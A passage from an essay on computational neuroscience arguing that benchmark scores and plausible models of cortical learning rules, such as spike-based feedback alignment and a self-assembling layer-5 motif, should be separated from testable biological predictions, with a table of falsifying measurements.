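People can also mistake a plausible model for evidence about how the brain learns. The Bern press release says that the new approach demonstrates how biological brains "can easily circumvent this problem", whereas the preprint calls the rule a suitable candidate and says that current data can't test it. The simulations show that a network with certain properties could align its feedback in this way, but not whether the cortex has those properties and uses them.

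Similarity scores can lead to the same mistake. In *Untrained CNNs*, Leutenegger found only one visual area, LOC, where trained networks resembled the brain more than an untrained network did. Networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity did not differ in how closely they resembled LOC. Someone who tested only one of these rules could have taken its score as support for that rule.

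Benchmarks can also lead researchers to build less biologically realistic models. The Bern group's largest test used a convolutional network, although no known process in a brain keeps weights equal across an image. The MIT team used still pictures and let the upward stream finish before the downward one began, while animals see and hear continuously. Both choices make comparison with earlier rules easier. But a researcher who added delays, spikes and continuous input would probably get a lower score, and readers who looked only at the score would think the more realistic model was worse.

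### Dividing the work

Researchers could reduce these risks by making separate claims for the two purposes. They should report the accuracy, speed and energy use of a rule meant for chips, measured on a physical device. If they propose a rule as a theory of the brain, they should say in advance what measurement would count against it. The prediction needs to specify the cells and the direction of the effect, because no experiment can count against a theory that allows any layout and any mismatch.

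Both recent models could meet this standard:

| Model | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-based alignment | In pairs of neurons that affect each other unequally, each one's total effect on the other, before and after a long period of irregular firing | The two effects don't become more alike |
| Self-assembling motif | Firing and synaptic change in cells of layers 2 and 3 while experimenters activate feedback from layer 5 | The feedback strongly drives the cells, or never affects which synapses change |

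The second test would work only if Liao and colleagues claimed that at least one cortical area has that layout. O'Reilly's theory is already that specific, because it predicts that blocking the bursts from layer 5 to the pulvinar will stop the cortex from learning to predict.

Theorists could also simulate what an experimenter would record under each rival rule, as Portes and colleagues did for the brain-machine interface. Experimenters could then choose tasks for which the simulated recordings differ. Some of the people who run the decisive experiments should have no stake in the result. O'Reilly co-wrote the slice study that supports the temporal-derivative rule, and Harnett works on both the mouse experiments and the MIT theory. Such overlap speeds up the exchange of ideas but makes replication by other laboratories more important.

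Benchmarks would still be useful in this arrangement for checking that a proposed learning rule for the brain can learn something hard. A rule that passed this check but failed its biological test would no longer be a candidate for how the cortex learns, but chip designers could keep using it.
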